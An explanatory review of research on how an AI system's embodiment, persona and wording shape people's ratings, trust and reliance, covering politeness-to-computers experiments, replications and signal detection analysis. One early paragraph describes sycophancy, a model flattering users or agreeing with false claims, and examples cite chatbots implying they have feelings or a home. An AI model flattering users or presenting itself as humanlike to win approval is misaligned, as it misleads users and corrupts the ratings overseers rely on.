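# How an AI System's Body, Persona and Presentation Change the Way People Evaluate It

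## What counts as presentation, and how could it change a judgment?

An AI system's presentation is everything people perceive about it other than the quality of its work: its body or on-screen face, its voice, its name, its manner, the label others give it and what it says about itself. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction have studied how such features affect users, first with desktop computers and later with robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Part of that research concerns evaluation. If two systems do equally good work but one has a friendlier voice, do people rate it higher, trust it more or overlook more of its mistakes?

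Here, an evaluator is anyone whose judgment of a system is recorded or acted on. This includes trainers, who reward or correct a robot as it learns, and raters, who pick the better of two outputs. Developers use the raters' preferences to rank and train models. Users evaluate a system when they click thumbs up or down. Testers look for failures before release, and supervisors watch a system at work and decide whether it may take its next action. By 2026, software and other AI models do much of the routine scoring, and a computer can check the answers to many tasks. Human judgment still matters for tasks without such a check, such as giving advice or writing an essay. Developers also use human ratings to calibrate automatic graders, and people still approve releases and risky actions.

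Presentation can't always be separated from work. An engineer can take the face off a robot without changing how well it stacks boxes, but a chatbot's manner and its work are in the same sentences. For a tutor or a companion, warmth is arguably part of the job. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, involves both presentation and work, since flattery is part of the model's manner, while agreeing with a false claim makes the answer worse.

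### The cues

A system's embodiment is the form in which it appears, such as plain text, a voice, an on-screen character or a physical robot. Its persona is the character it displays through its name, tone, personality and statements about itself. Either can contain humanlike cues, which are features such as a face or the word "I" that can lead people to see the system as a person. People who respond by attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to the system are anthropomorphizing it.

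The same cue can lead people to make different attributions, or none. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room, and an engineer may attribute nothing to it at all. People also read intentions into machines that nobody designed to look human. Researchers often use one word for both the cue and the attribution, a confusion that Bhatti and Robert also criticise in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots*. In an experiment, a researcher who adds a face has changed a cue, and still has to measure whether people anthropomorphised the system more as a result.

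Researchers classify presentation cues in several ways. *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019) draws on a scattered literature to sort cues into verbal, visual, auditory and "invisible" ones, the last including response time. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reproduces this scheme. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) adds signs of reasoning, such as self-correction or expressed doubt. For questions about evaluation, it is more useful to group cues by what a designer can change separately, namely looks, voice, wording, behaviour and stated identity.

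Looks include faces, bodies and avatars. According to Phillips and de Visser, people infer feelings and moral capacities from a robot's facial features, and capacities for physical action from its arms, legs and hands. Voice adds intonation, accent and emotional inflection, which listeners process automatically. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that synthetic speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even to users who know the speaker is artificial.

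Wording is the most varied form of presentation. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a text seem humanlike, based on 395 real outputs from 50 sources. Some are blatant, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me." Others are easier to miss. Meta's chatbot mentioned an air conditioner that it "never ended up using", which implies that it has a home and a body. The same company's system also wrote "Haha, I'm just an AI", which sounds like an amused person even as it denies being human.

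Behaviour includes gaze, gesture, pauses and typing indicators. Stated identity includes the name, the gender and any claim that the system is a human or a machine, whether made by the system or by the people who introduce it.

A cue's effect can depend on which other cues accompany it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises experiments by Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl in which nonverbal cues such as typing indicators and emoticons made a chatbot seem less humanlike when used alone, but more humanlike when combined with a human identity or humanlike language. In theory, some cues are also stronger than others. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) class faces, gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and humanlike or animal-like shapes as primary cues, each sufficient to evoke a social response. They class language as secondary because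 its effect depends so much on style.

### The basic experiment

To test whether presentation affects judgment, researchers keep the performance fixed, vary only the presentation, and compare the judgments of people randomly assigned to each version. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) did this with a simulated financial adviser. Its picture was either a computer or a photograph of a man, its name was "bot#156" or "David", and its style was procedural or friendly. Each of 1,256 people consulted one of the eight combinations about investing their savings, then rated how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation looked.

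The friendly style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph raised it by a borderline 0.20, and the name had no effect. The fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machinelike one, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations (d = 0.35). Style had a larger effect than the photograph, which fits poorly with a ranking that puts faces above language, although a still photograph beside a chat window is a weak facial cue.

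Reani and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the eight versions, whether trust in the adviser's competence or trust based on warmth. People who saw the adviser as more humanlike did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for warmth, and the researchers conclude that the cues work indirectly, through perceived humanlikeness. The evidence for this is weaker than the randomised comparison, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the adviser as humanlike. Someone who is fond of chatbots may rate the adviser highly on both humanlikeness and trust. However, the cues could still have a small effect on trust. If the link between humanlikeness and trust in competence were wholly causal, the two extreme versions should differ in that kind of trust by only about 0.14 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.39), and a comparison between groups of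 roughly 157 people would usually not detect a difference that small.

A study's findings depend on what it measures as well as what it varies. Trust is a stated attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is what people do, such as accepting advice or skipping a check. The participants who consulted "David" reported their trust and perceived risk, but a person can report moderate trust in an adviser and still hand over their savings, or report high trust and refuse to.

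### When a cue is fair evidence

An evaluator can be right to respond to presentation when it helps predict errors. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and attaches "I'm not certain" to 30. If 13 of those 30 are wrong, against 7 of the other 70, the phrase is a good reason to check an answer more closely. If the system instead attaches the phrase at random, about 6 of the 30 will be wrong, the same 20 percent as in the full set, and marking answers down for including it is a bias.

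A cue is evidence to the extent that it tracks the quality of the work, and any weight people give it beyond that is bias. People can also give a cue too little weight. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) examined how well people could tell AI from human partners in text conversations. A statistical model could separate the two quite well using features such as tone and conversational style, but participants made only weak use of these features when guessing.

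The basic experiment deliberately varies a cue independently of the system's quality. A difference in ratings therefore shows that the cue influenced people, but not that relying on it is foolish elsewhere, since a polished interface may well come from a more careful developer. Xiao and colleagues recommend that designers match the strength of humanlike cues to the system's real competence. They argue that a face leads to discomfort or rejection when it makes people expect more than the system can deliver, and people may also judge errors against those expectations.

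### Leniency and loss of sensitivity

Presentation could make an evaluator more forgiving or worse at telling good work from bad. Both effects let errors through, but they need different remedies. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between them.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The evaluator faults every answer whose impression passes a threshold. The proportion of wrong answers that the evaluator catches is then

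hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

and the proportion of good answers that the evaluator wrongly faults is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is a different quantity from the effect size d. The letter c is the threshold, measured in the same units from the midpoint between the curves: zero is neutral, and a positive value is lenient. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into the proportion lying below it. Φ(0), for instance, is one half.

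Take the system with 20 wrong answers in 100 again.

| Evaluator | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 20 | Good answers wrongly faulted, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0 | about 15 | about 18 |
| More lenient | 1.5 | 0.5 | about 12 | about 8 |
| Less sensitive | 0.8 | 0 | about 13 | about 28 |

Leniency raises the threshold for reporting a fault, so the evaluator reports fewer faults in the same performance. The lenient evaluator misses three more errors but wrongly faults ten fewer good answers, and the share of answers accepted rises from about two thirds to 80 percent. Anyone who looked only at the approval rate would think the system had improved. The less sensitive evaluator accepts fewer answers than at the start, but errors make up about 12 percent of the accepted answers, up from 7 percent.

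Asking a lenient evaluator to be stricter can undo the whole change, but it does not restore lost sensitivity. With d′ at 0.8, an evaluator could catch 15 errors again only by wrongly faulting about 38 of the 80 good answers.

An experiment therefore needs to include both good and bad work. Suppose a researcher shows people only wrong answers, and a friendly face reduces the number they catch from 15 to 12. Either a threshold shift of 0.5 or a drop in sensitivity from 1.5 to 0.5 would produce that result. Including good answers makes the two easy to tell apart, because an evaluator whose threshold shifted would wrongly fault about 8 of them, while one whose sensitivity dropped would wrongly fault about 32.

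Even then, the method records what evaluators report, which may differ from what they think. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that are polite or make a good impression rather than accurate ones. A rater who notices a mistake but excuses it to be kind gives the same scores as one whose standards have dropped.

### Why people might respond socially to a machine

The best-known explanation is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) hypothesis, which holds that people apply social rules to machines without meaning to. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on thirty-five studies of computers, television and other media, including one in which people seemed to be polite to a computer. They argued that the human brain evolved in a world where anything that acted socially was a person, so it responds socially to a talking machine before people have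 time to reflect. They allowed that people can override this response, but said that doing so takes effort and tends to fail when people are tired or distracted. If that is right, a rater at the end of a long shift should be easier to sway than a fresh one.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) explains that CASA applies only to a machine that shows "enough" social cues and that people see as a source of communication rather than a channel. Nobody has fixed how many cues are enough. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when an effect fails to appear, a defender can always say there were too few cues.

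The strong claim that people treat machines just as they treat people looks wrong. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) kept an interviewer's behaviour the same and changed only whether participants thought it was a human or a computer. Participants made more interpersonal displays and tried harder to engage or appease the interviewer when they thought it was human. Schechtman likewise found that people converse differently with programs than with partners they believe to be human. But evaluations can be affected even if people treat machines only partly like people, because a little courtesy towards a chatbot can raise the score a rater gives it.

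Gambino and colleagues suggest that people have since learned separate habits for dealing with machines and apply them just as automatically. If so, the effects would change as a technology becomes familiar. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) found no sign of the original effect in a direct replication and suggests that CASA may hold only for emerging technology. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the classic experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots remember and adapt to their users.

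CASA explains little about why two people react differently to the same machine. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism that addresses this, and *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies it to AI characters. "Elicited agent knowledge" is how readily a person's knowledge of humans comes to mind, which humanlike cues increase. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand and predict, which leads people to attribute human intentions to a system that behaves unpredictably. "Sociality motivation" is the need for company. A designer controls the cues but not how lonely the evaluator is, so the same interface could have a strong effect on one evaluator and none on another.

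Many researchers think cues affect people's responses by creating social presence, the feeling of being with someone rather than using a tool. People may still have this feeling when they know the system is an AI. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes that telling people they are dealing with an AI does not remove any of the cues, although it may change how people interpret them.

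That raises the question of whether people believe, on some level, that the machine is like a person. Reeves and Nass regarded this belief, anthropomorphism, as rare and mistaken, and the social response as a reflex that people deny having. Later researchers allowed for a "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people describe a machine in human terms without endorsing the description. Kim and Sundar's *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) varied how interactive a health website was and whether it had a humanlike character, and found evidence for mindless anthropomorphism. Xu, Chen and Huang's *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (2022) used the responses of 834 participants, without asking them outright, to map how technologies differ in social presence and trustworthiness. The maps fitted the mindless account better.

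Some evidence suggests that people do not always respond to these cues automatically. Xu and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which participants under mental load grew more suspicious of a computer's feedback, although an automatic response should have made them more accepting. They also cite one in which some participants laughed at a robot's humanlike greeting, apparently because they noticed how odd it was. Whether a response is automatic is hard to establish, partly because a questionnaire about humanlikeness makes people reflect, and a mindless response involves no reflection. The distinction matters for evaluations because correcting a false belief might fix a deliberate response, but an automatic one would probably persist until someone removed the cue or gave the evaluator time to think.

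## Do people rate a system more kindly when it asks about itself?

Of the social responses that the CASA hypothesis predicts, politeness is the most relevant to evaluation. Reeves and Nass give the example of phoning a reader to ask about their book. The reader would probably call it fine, but might answer more frankly if someone else asked. Reeves and Nass argue that people are polite to computers in the same way. If they are right, a system can get a better rating just by asking the question itself, and evaluators cannot interpret a rating without knowing who or what asked.

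### The original experiment

The main evidence comes from two experiments that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in full in 1999. Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment in 2022 using the original scripts, and describes the procedure step by step.

A desktop computer tutored participants by presenting 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asking after each one how much they already knew about it. To make the session feel interactive, the experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts to suit them from a stock of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The computer then gave a 12-question multiple-choice test. Participants believed the questions had objectively correct answers, but there were none. The computer told everyone that the same eight answers were right, and after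 each question it praised its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well," which made it clear that the polite reply would be a favourable one.

The groups differed only in how they evaluated the tutor. Ten participants answered questions about it on the computer they had used for the tutoring, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. They rated how well 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm", described the tutoring and the marking, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

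To keep humanlike cues out of this version, Nass and colleagues used no pictures or sounds and had the tutor call itself "this computer", never "I". The participants used computers daily and had no obvious reason to be polite to one. Even so, those who answered on the tutoring computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered on the other computer. The first group's answers also varied less from person to person. Nass and colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions vary more than polite answers.

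The other experiment, in which the computer spoke, produced the same pattern. Across both experiments, the effects ranged from d = 1.07 to d = 2.06, including comparisons with the other computer and with paper. With effects of this size, the average person in the same-computer group was more favourable than about 86 to 98 percent of the comparison group.

### What ten people per group can show

The typical effect in social psychology is nearer 0.4, and part of the gap is a matter of arithmetic. To compare two groups of n people each, researchers calculate

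t = d × √(n/2)

where d is the difference in the sample. With ten people per group, t has to exceed 2.10 to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, so d has to exceed 2.10/√5, or 0.94. An experiment of this size therefore can't produce a significant result that is also modest.

Suppose the true effect was 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium. Samples of ten vary so much that the observed d would still pass 0.94 about 18 percent of the time. The experiments that passed would show an average effect of about 1.2, more than double the truth. If journals then published only the significant results, readers would see only these exaggerated effects, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

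If the true effect were medium (d = 0.5), two independent experiments with samples this small would both detect it only about 3 percent of the time. The two successes are therefore some evidence that the effect was larger than medium among those participants, unless other attempts failed and went unpublished. The published figures for the comparison between the two computers imply a d of about 1.6, but the size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6.

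### Computers, phones and handheld devices

Heyselaar's experiment was the closest replication of the original. Of 132 participants, 74 evaluated the tutor on the computer they had used and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7 (d = −0.03), and their answers varied about as much. Heyselaar left out the paper condition because a difference between paper and screen could come from the medium rather than from politeness.

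Scores given on the tutoring computer hardly changed between the two studies (5.6 and 5.7), but scores given on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. Perhaps people now rate a desktop computer honestly wherever they sit, and these participants liked the tutor more than the earlier ones did. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case participants might have been polite on both machines. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and since only ten people produced the original 4.5, some of the rise could be chance.

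Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) had 72 people evaluate their experience on the same computer or a different one, and on the same website or a different one. Changing the website made a significant difference (d = 0.49), although the confidence interval was wide (0.02 to 0.96), while changing the computer did not. If that result holds, people may direct their courtesy at the website and treat the computer as only a way to reach it.

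Carolus and colleagues (2018) asked 108 people to try out a smartphone and then evaluate it on that phone, on another phone or on their own. Scores given on the first two did not differ significantly. People who answered on their own phone were more critical (d = 0.57), and the researchers suggest that they felt closer to their own device and so answered more honestly. An equally plausible explanation is that holding a familiar phone reminded them of what the other one lacked.

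*The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002) found the opposite effect. Twenty-five people carried out seven tasks on a handheld computer or early smartphone, and they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Their performance on the tasks explained their attitudes much better than the device's presence did. With so few people, the reversal may be noise, but it would be unlikely if people followed a strong politeness rule.

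*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) tested children and adults with a tutorial about animals on desktop and handheld computers. Neither age group rated the computer more kindly when it asked about itself. Children tend to give high ratings anyway, which leaves little room for politeness to raise them. In Chiasson's separate experiment on praise, they averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for adults. The adults in that experiment did give higher ratings when the computer had praised them.

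### Characters, robots and speakers

A desktop computer has few humanlike cues, so people might be polite only to a system with a face, a body or a voice. In *Media Equation Revisited* (2009), Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized male character on a screen. Some then answered Max's questions about the conversation, some filled in a paper questionnaire while facing Max, and others did so in another room. The researchers measured how people rated Max's competence, friendliness, naturalness and activity.

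Hoffmann and colleagues found one significant difference. People rated Max as more competent when Max asked than when they wrote their answers in the same room (d = 0.66). This is weak evidence of politeness, because the study made two comparisons on each of four scales, and eight independent tests would yield at least one false positive about a third of the time even if politeness played no part. The pattern is also odd, because the people in the other room should have been the frankest. They did rule out one rival explanation, that people were being polite to Max's programmer.

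FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 1999 study and classes it as failed. In that experiment, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), 107 people at a military university in Munich chatted with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. A hidden operator chose Pepper's lines from a script. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours for about a minute and a half. Then either Pepper itself, a tablet or a smaller humanoid robot called NAO asked participants how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been, and they answered aloud.

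On a five-point scale, Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was significant. Politeness would predict the gap between Pepper and NAO, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The tablet's figure is harder to reconcile with the theory, because people felt less social presence with the tablet than with Pepper and so should have been franker with it. The tablet group also rated the quality of the conversation highest.

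With about 36 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.67 standard deviations, but only about a 24 percent chance of detecting one of 0.3. The test was also mild, because Pepper called itself "robot 1" in the questions instead of "me", and the robots kept still while asking. People also had little to complain about, rating the conversation's quality above 4 out of 5 on average, so they had little need to inflate their ratings out of politeness.

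The clearest positive result since the 1990s comes from the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with no face or body. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), 100 people interacted with an Echo and rated it more favourably on the device itself than on a separate computer. But the Echo has no screen, so moving the evaluation to a computer may also have replaced spoken answers with a written form. People might give kinder answers aloud than in writing, whichever device they are rating. The advantage disappeared in the Munich experiment, where people spoke their answers to all three devices.

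The table gives the main comparisons with an available effect size and interval. A positive d means people gave a better rating when the system asked about itself. The intervals for Nass, Hoffmann and Heyselaar are approximate, calculated from the reported results and group sizes.

| Experiment | What people rated | Compared with | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | Desktop tutor | Identical computer | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
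| Hoffmann and colleagues | Max's competence | Paper, same room | 0.66 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Pepper's likeability | NAO | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Pepper's likeability | Tablet | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.41 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Conversation with Pepper | NAO | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.54 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Conversation with Pepper | Tablet | −0.38 | −0.86 to 0.10 |
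| Heyselaar | Desktop tutor | Identical computer | −0.03 | −0.37 to 0.31 |

Heyselaar's interval excludes an effect close to the original size, at least for desktop computers today, so the large effect has failed to replicate. A small effect remains possible, because that interval and most of the others don't exclude 0.2. Detecting an effect that small would require far bigger experiments.

### Why the results differ

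If Heyselaar is right that only emerging technology gets a social response, positive results should cluster among new devices. But Goldstein's participants had never used a handheld computer, and they showed the opposite of the politeness effect. The 107 people who met Pepper showed no clear effect, though only five had taken part in a robot experiment before. Novelty may still matter, but it is a poor predictor of which studies find the effect.

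Another possibility is that people are polite only when an honest answer would be unkind. This would explain the result with Pepper, whose conversation people enjoyed. It explains Heyselaar's result less well, because the tutor's boasting gave people something to resent and the scores had plenty of room to rise or fall. Goldstein and colleagues also wondered whether politeness depends on how well the device performs, but their sample was too small to tell.

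None of the comparisons in the table is between good and bad work, so even the positive results don't show whether people also became worse at telling a good system from a poor one.

People may also behave more courteously towards a system without rating it more kindly. Aharoni and Fridlund ran mock job interviews with 40 students. Those who thought the interviewer was human tried harder to engage it but rated it no differently from the other students. The experimenter handed out the rating form afterwards, so the interviewer never asked about itself. Being told they had got the job led students to rate the interviewer as more likeable and more expert, whether or not they thought it was human. The experiment had too little statistical power to rule out an effect of believing the interviewer was human on ratings, but the participant's own outcome mattered more, as it did with the handheld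 computers.

### Does a more humanlike questioner get kinder answers?

Survey researchers have studied a related problem with much larger samples. They worry that a friendly interface will bring back the embarrassment people feel in front of a human interviewer and make them less truthful about drinking or drugs. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested this with a web questionnaire that 3,047 people completed. The page showed a photograph of a male or female researcher, or just the study's logo. The wording was either impersonal or chatty, and the chatty version thanked people by name and repeated their earlier answers.

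The chatty wording changed almost nothing. On a 20-point scale of how much people try to make a good impression, the group that got the impersonal version averaged 8.84 and the group that got the chatty one averaged 8.91. The groups averaged 3.27 and 3.30 embarrassing admissions out of a possible seven. With about 1,500 people in each group, a simple comparison would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.1. The photographs had one predicted effect. People who saw the woman expressed slightly more feminist attitudes than those who saw the man, a difference of 0.42 points on a scale from 8 to 24.

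This is good evidence that a picture and some friendly phrases don't make people much less candid about themselves. It is only indirect evidence about politeness, because the reported results cover people's answers about themselves and about men and women, not their opinion of the survey. Still, Tourangeau and colleagues suggest a reason why laboratory effects might be smaller elsewhere. Students in a laboratory know they are in an experiment and may look for clues to its purpose, while people answering a survey at home are often distracted and take the questions at face value.

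### Chatbots and AI interviewers

No published experiment with a language-model chatbot appears to have isolated the effect of who asks for the rating. Recent studies of AI interviewers come close, since they involve long conversations followed by an evaluation, but they were designed to answer other questions. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview people about migration policy, by voice or text, in a study with 571 respondents. Those who completed the interview rated it at least as highly as an ordinary survey. They all gave their ratings in a standard questionnaire afterwards, so nobody knows whether they would have been kinder if the AI interviewer had asked for the ratings itself. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also collected opinions of its AI interviewer through a separate form, in Google Forms,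 and had no comparison group with a human interviewer.

The older experiments have led researchers to opposite expectations about chatbots. Heyselaar warns that people may stop treating chatbots socially once they become ordinary. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but predicts that CASA still applies to chatbots, because they are an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than desktop computers. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither comes from a test of the politeness effect with a chatbot.

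The way people talk to chatbots gives only a hint of how they would rate one that asked about itself. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations. It was blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening, in 81.5 percent and polite in only 5.6 percent. People who are usually curt with a chatbot seem less likely to be elaborately courteous when rating it. But they may still answer kindly when the system itself asks, and the classification covers users' general tone, not their ratings.

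### When the chatbot asks for the rating

A chatbot that writes "Did I help you today?" is closer to the original idea than many of the later experiments. It uses the first person, which Pepper did not, and it asks during a social exchange that may have lasted an hour. If it has a memory, the user might also have a practical reason to be nice. A thumbs-up button under the answer is different because it belongs to the application, and the user may not feel that the chatbot is asking anything. The website experiment by Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula suggests that what counts as "the same system" may depend on whom people think they are dealing with, which for a chatbot could be the character, the application or the company.

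Even a small effect could matter for some uses of the rating. Suppose 70 percent of users would give a thumbs up if they rated honestly, and being asked by the chatbot raises their judgments by 0.2 standard deviations. Approval would then rise to about 77 percent with no improvement in the answers. A company could still compare two models that ask in the same way, since most of the shift would cancel out. But the comparison would be misleading if one chatbot's persona drew more courtesy than the other's, or if the company compared this month's ratings from inside the chat with last month's from an emailed form.

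Developers could measure this by randomly varying whether the chatbot or a separate form asks for the rating, after conversations whose quality they already know. They would need about 390 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a lot for a laboratory study but very little for a popular chatbot. They would also have to count the people who don't respond, because if satisfied users were more likely to answer when the chatbot asked, its average rating would be higher even if nobody was being polite.

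## Does a humanlike face or body make people trust and rely on a system more?

On average, people report somewhat more trust in a system with humanlike features, but there is much less evidence that they rely on it more. Reliance matters more than reported trust for anyone supervising a system, because errors get through when nobody checks its output.

### Pooled results

*Talking body* summarises two large meta-analyses that found humanlike design has a positive effect on trust. In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 78 studies of human-robot interaction with about 6,000 participants. *Talking body* reports that they found a medium-sized effect on perceived trust (d of about 0.5). Blut and colleagues pooled 108 samples with about 11,000 people who dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. Their paper, *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*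 (2021), adds that the effect on customers' intention to use a robot depends on the kind of service and the robot's apparent gender. Perceived trust and intentions are self-reported, so neither result settles whether people rely on humanlike systems more.

An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues did separate reports from behaviour. It covered 25 studies from 1996 to 2005 of interfaces with humanlike faces. According to Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, adding a face explained about 2 percent of the variance in what people reported and 2 percent in what they did. For two groups of equal size, this converts to an effect size by

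d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

where r is the square root of the share of variance explained. Two percent gives a d of about 0.29. Making the face more realistic raised reported trust by a further 0.2 or so and had no effect on behaviour. However, the behavioural measures included task performance, and doing a task well with a face on the screen is different from relying on it. Yee and colleagues also worried that participants were partly giving the researchers the responses they seemed to want.

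Some of the disagreement in this field is probably noise, because an effect of this size would produce conflicting results even if nothing else varied between studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five studies of humanlike qualities, with an average of 197 participants. Several found no effect on trust, or found one only under certain conditions. A study that splits 197 people into two equal groups has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.29.

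A robot's looks also affect trust less than its performance does. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which performance, including reliability and failure rate, affected trust more than anything else they examined.

### A robot in the room

Physical presence is separate from humanlike looks, because the same robot can stand in front of a person or appear on a screen. Jamy Li's 2015 survey of such comparisons found physical robots more persuasive and more appealing than on-screen agents. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to comply with a robot's odd requests, such as throwing books into the rubbish, when the robot was physically present. But *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the advantage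 of physical robots has not replicated consistently.

Holbrook and colleagues tested this with a much graver decision. They had 135 people play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot, either life-sized in the room or projected onto a screen at the same height, then agreed or disagreed with them. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

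When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. The reversal rate, a direct measure of reliance, showed no difference between the physical and the projected robot, although people rated the physical one as slightly more intelligent (d = 0.36). The study could have missed a modest effect on behaviour, because with only about 400 disagreements per version, the margin of error on a difference in reversal rates is at least 7 percentage points.

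### Faces, voices and advice

In a follow-up, Holbrook and colleagues had 423 people do the same task online with one of three virtual advisers. One was the humanlike robot from before, which spoke, gestured and changed its expression. Another, an inert machine with a camera, responded in the same words. The third looked identical to the second but, after a spoken introduction, gave its verdicts only in a text box.

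| Virtual adviser | Participants | Answers reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike robot that talks | 146 | 67.9% |
| Machine that talks | 139 | 68.9% |
| Machine with a text box | 138 | 65.1% |

Talking had little effect, and adding a humanlike body did not increase it. Holbrook and colleagues describe the humanlike robot's advantage over the text box as modest but statistically significant, but their statistical model also includes the rounds in which the adviser agreed. For the disagreements alone, the gap is 2.8 points with a margin of error of at least 4.5 points, so the evidence for even this small effect is weak. The text box result is the most worrying, because people gave up their own answer about two thirds of the time for a machine with hardly any humanlike cues. Across the three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, worse than guessing, when the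 adviser disagreed.

The best-known positive result is from a 2014 driving-simulator study by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, in which people reported more trust in a self-driving car when it had a name, a gender and a human voice. The researchers also measured startle and heart rate during an unavoidable collision and interpreted the results as further signs of confidence in the car. But participants had no decision to make in the collision, so these measurements don't show whether they would rely on the car. Because the name, gender and voice were combined, the experiment can't separate their effects.

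Carter and colleagues used that combination and tested what a face would add. After five exclusions, they had 93 participants, who looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified 96 ships by type and direction. A system called SAM, which always had a man's name and voice, gave advice that participants could accept or reject. SAM was always right in clear weather and never right in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Some participants saw a picture of a humanoid robot, which other people had picked from ten candidates as looking the most competent and trustworthy. The rest saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

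Stated trust averaged 4.93 with either picture. To measure reliance, Carter and colleagues calculated d′, or how well people distinguished SAM's good advice from its bad advice. It averaged 3.06 with the humanoid and 2.87 with the lens, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. With about 46 people per picture, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. And d′ would not reflect a face's effect if it only made people more willing to accept advice, good or bad.

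People who saw the humanoid did not rate SAM as any more humanlike than people who saw the lens did. When Carter and colleagues later showed 17 people both pictures, this group rated the humanoid as far more humanlike, so the difference is obvious side by side. People may hardly notice a still picture when they are busy with a task and a human voice is already talking to them. If so, the experiment is better evidence about small pictures than about faces in general.

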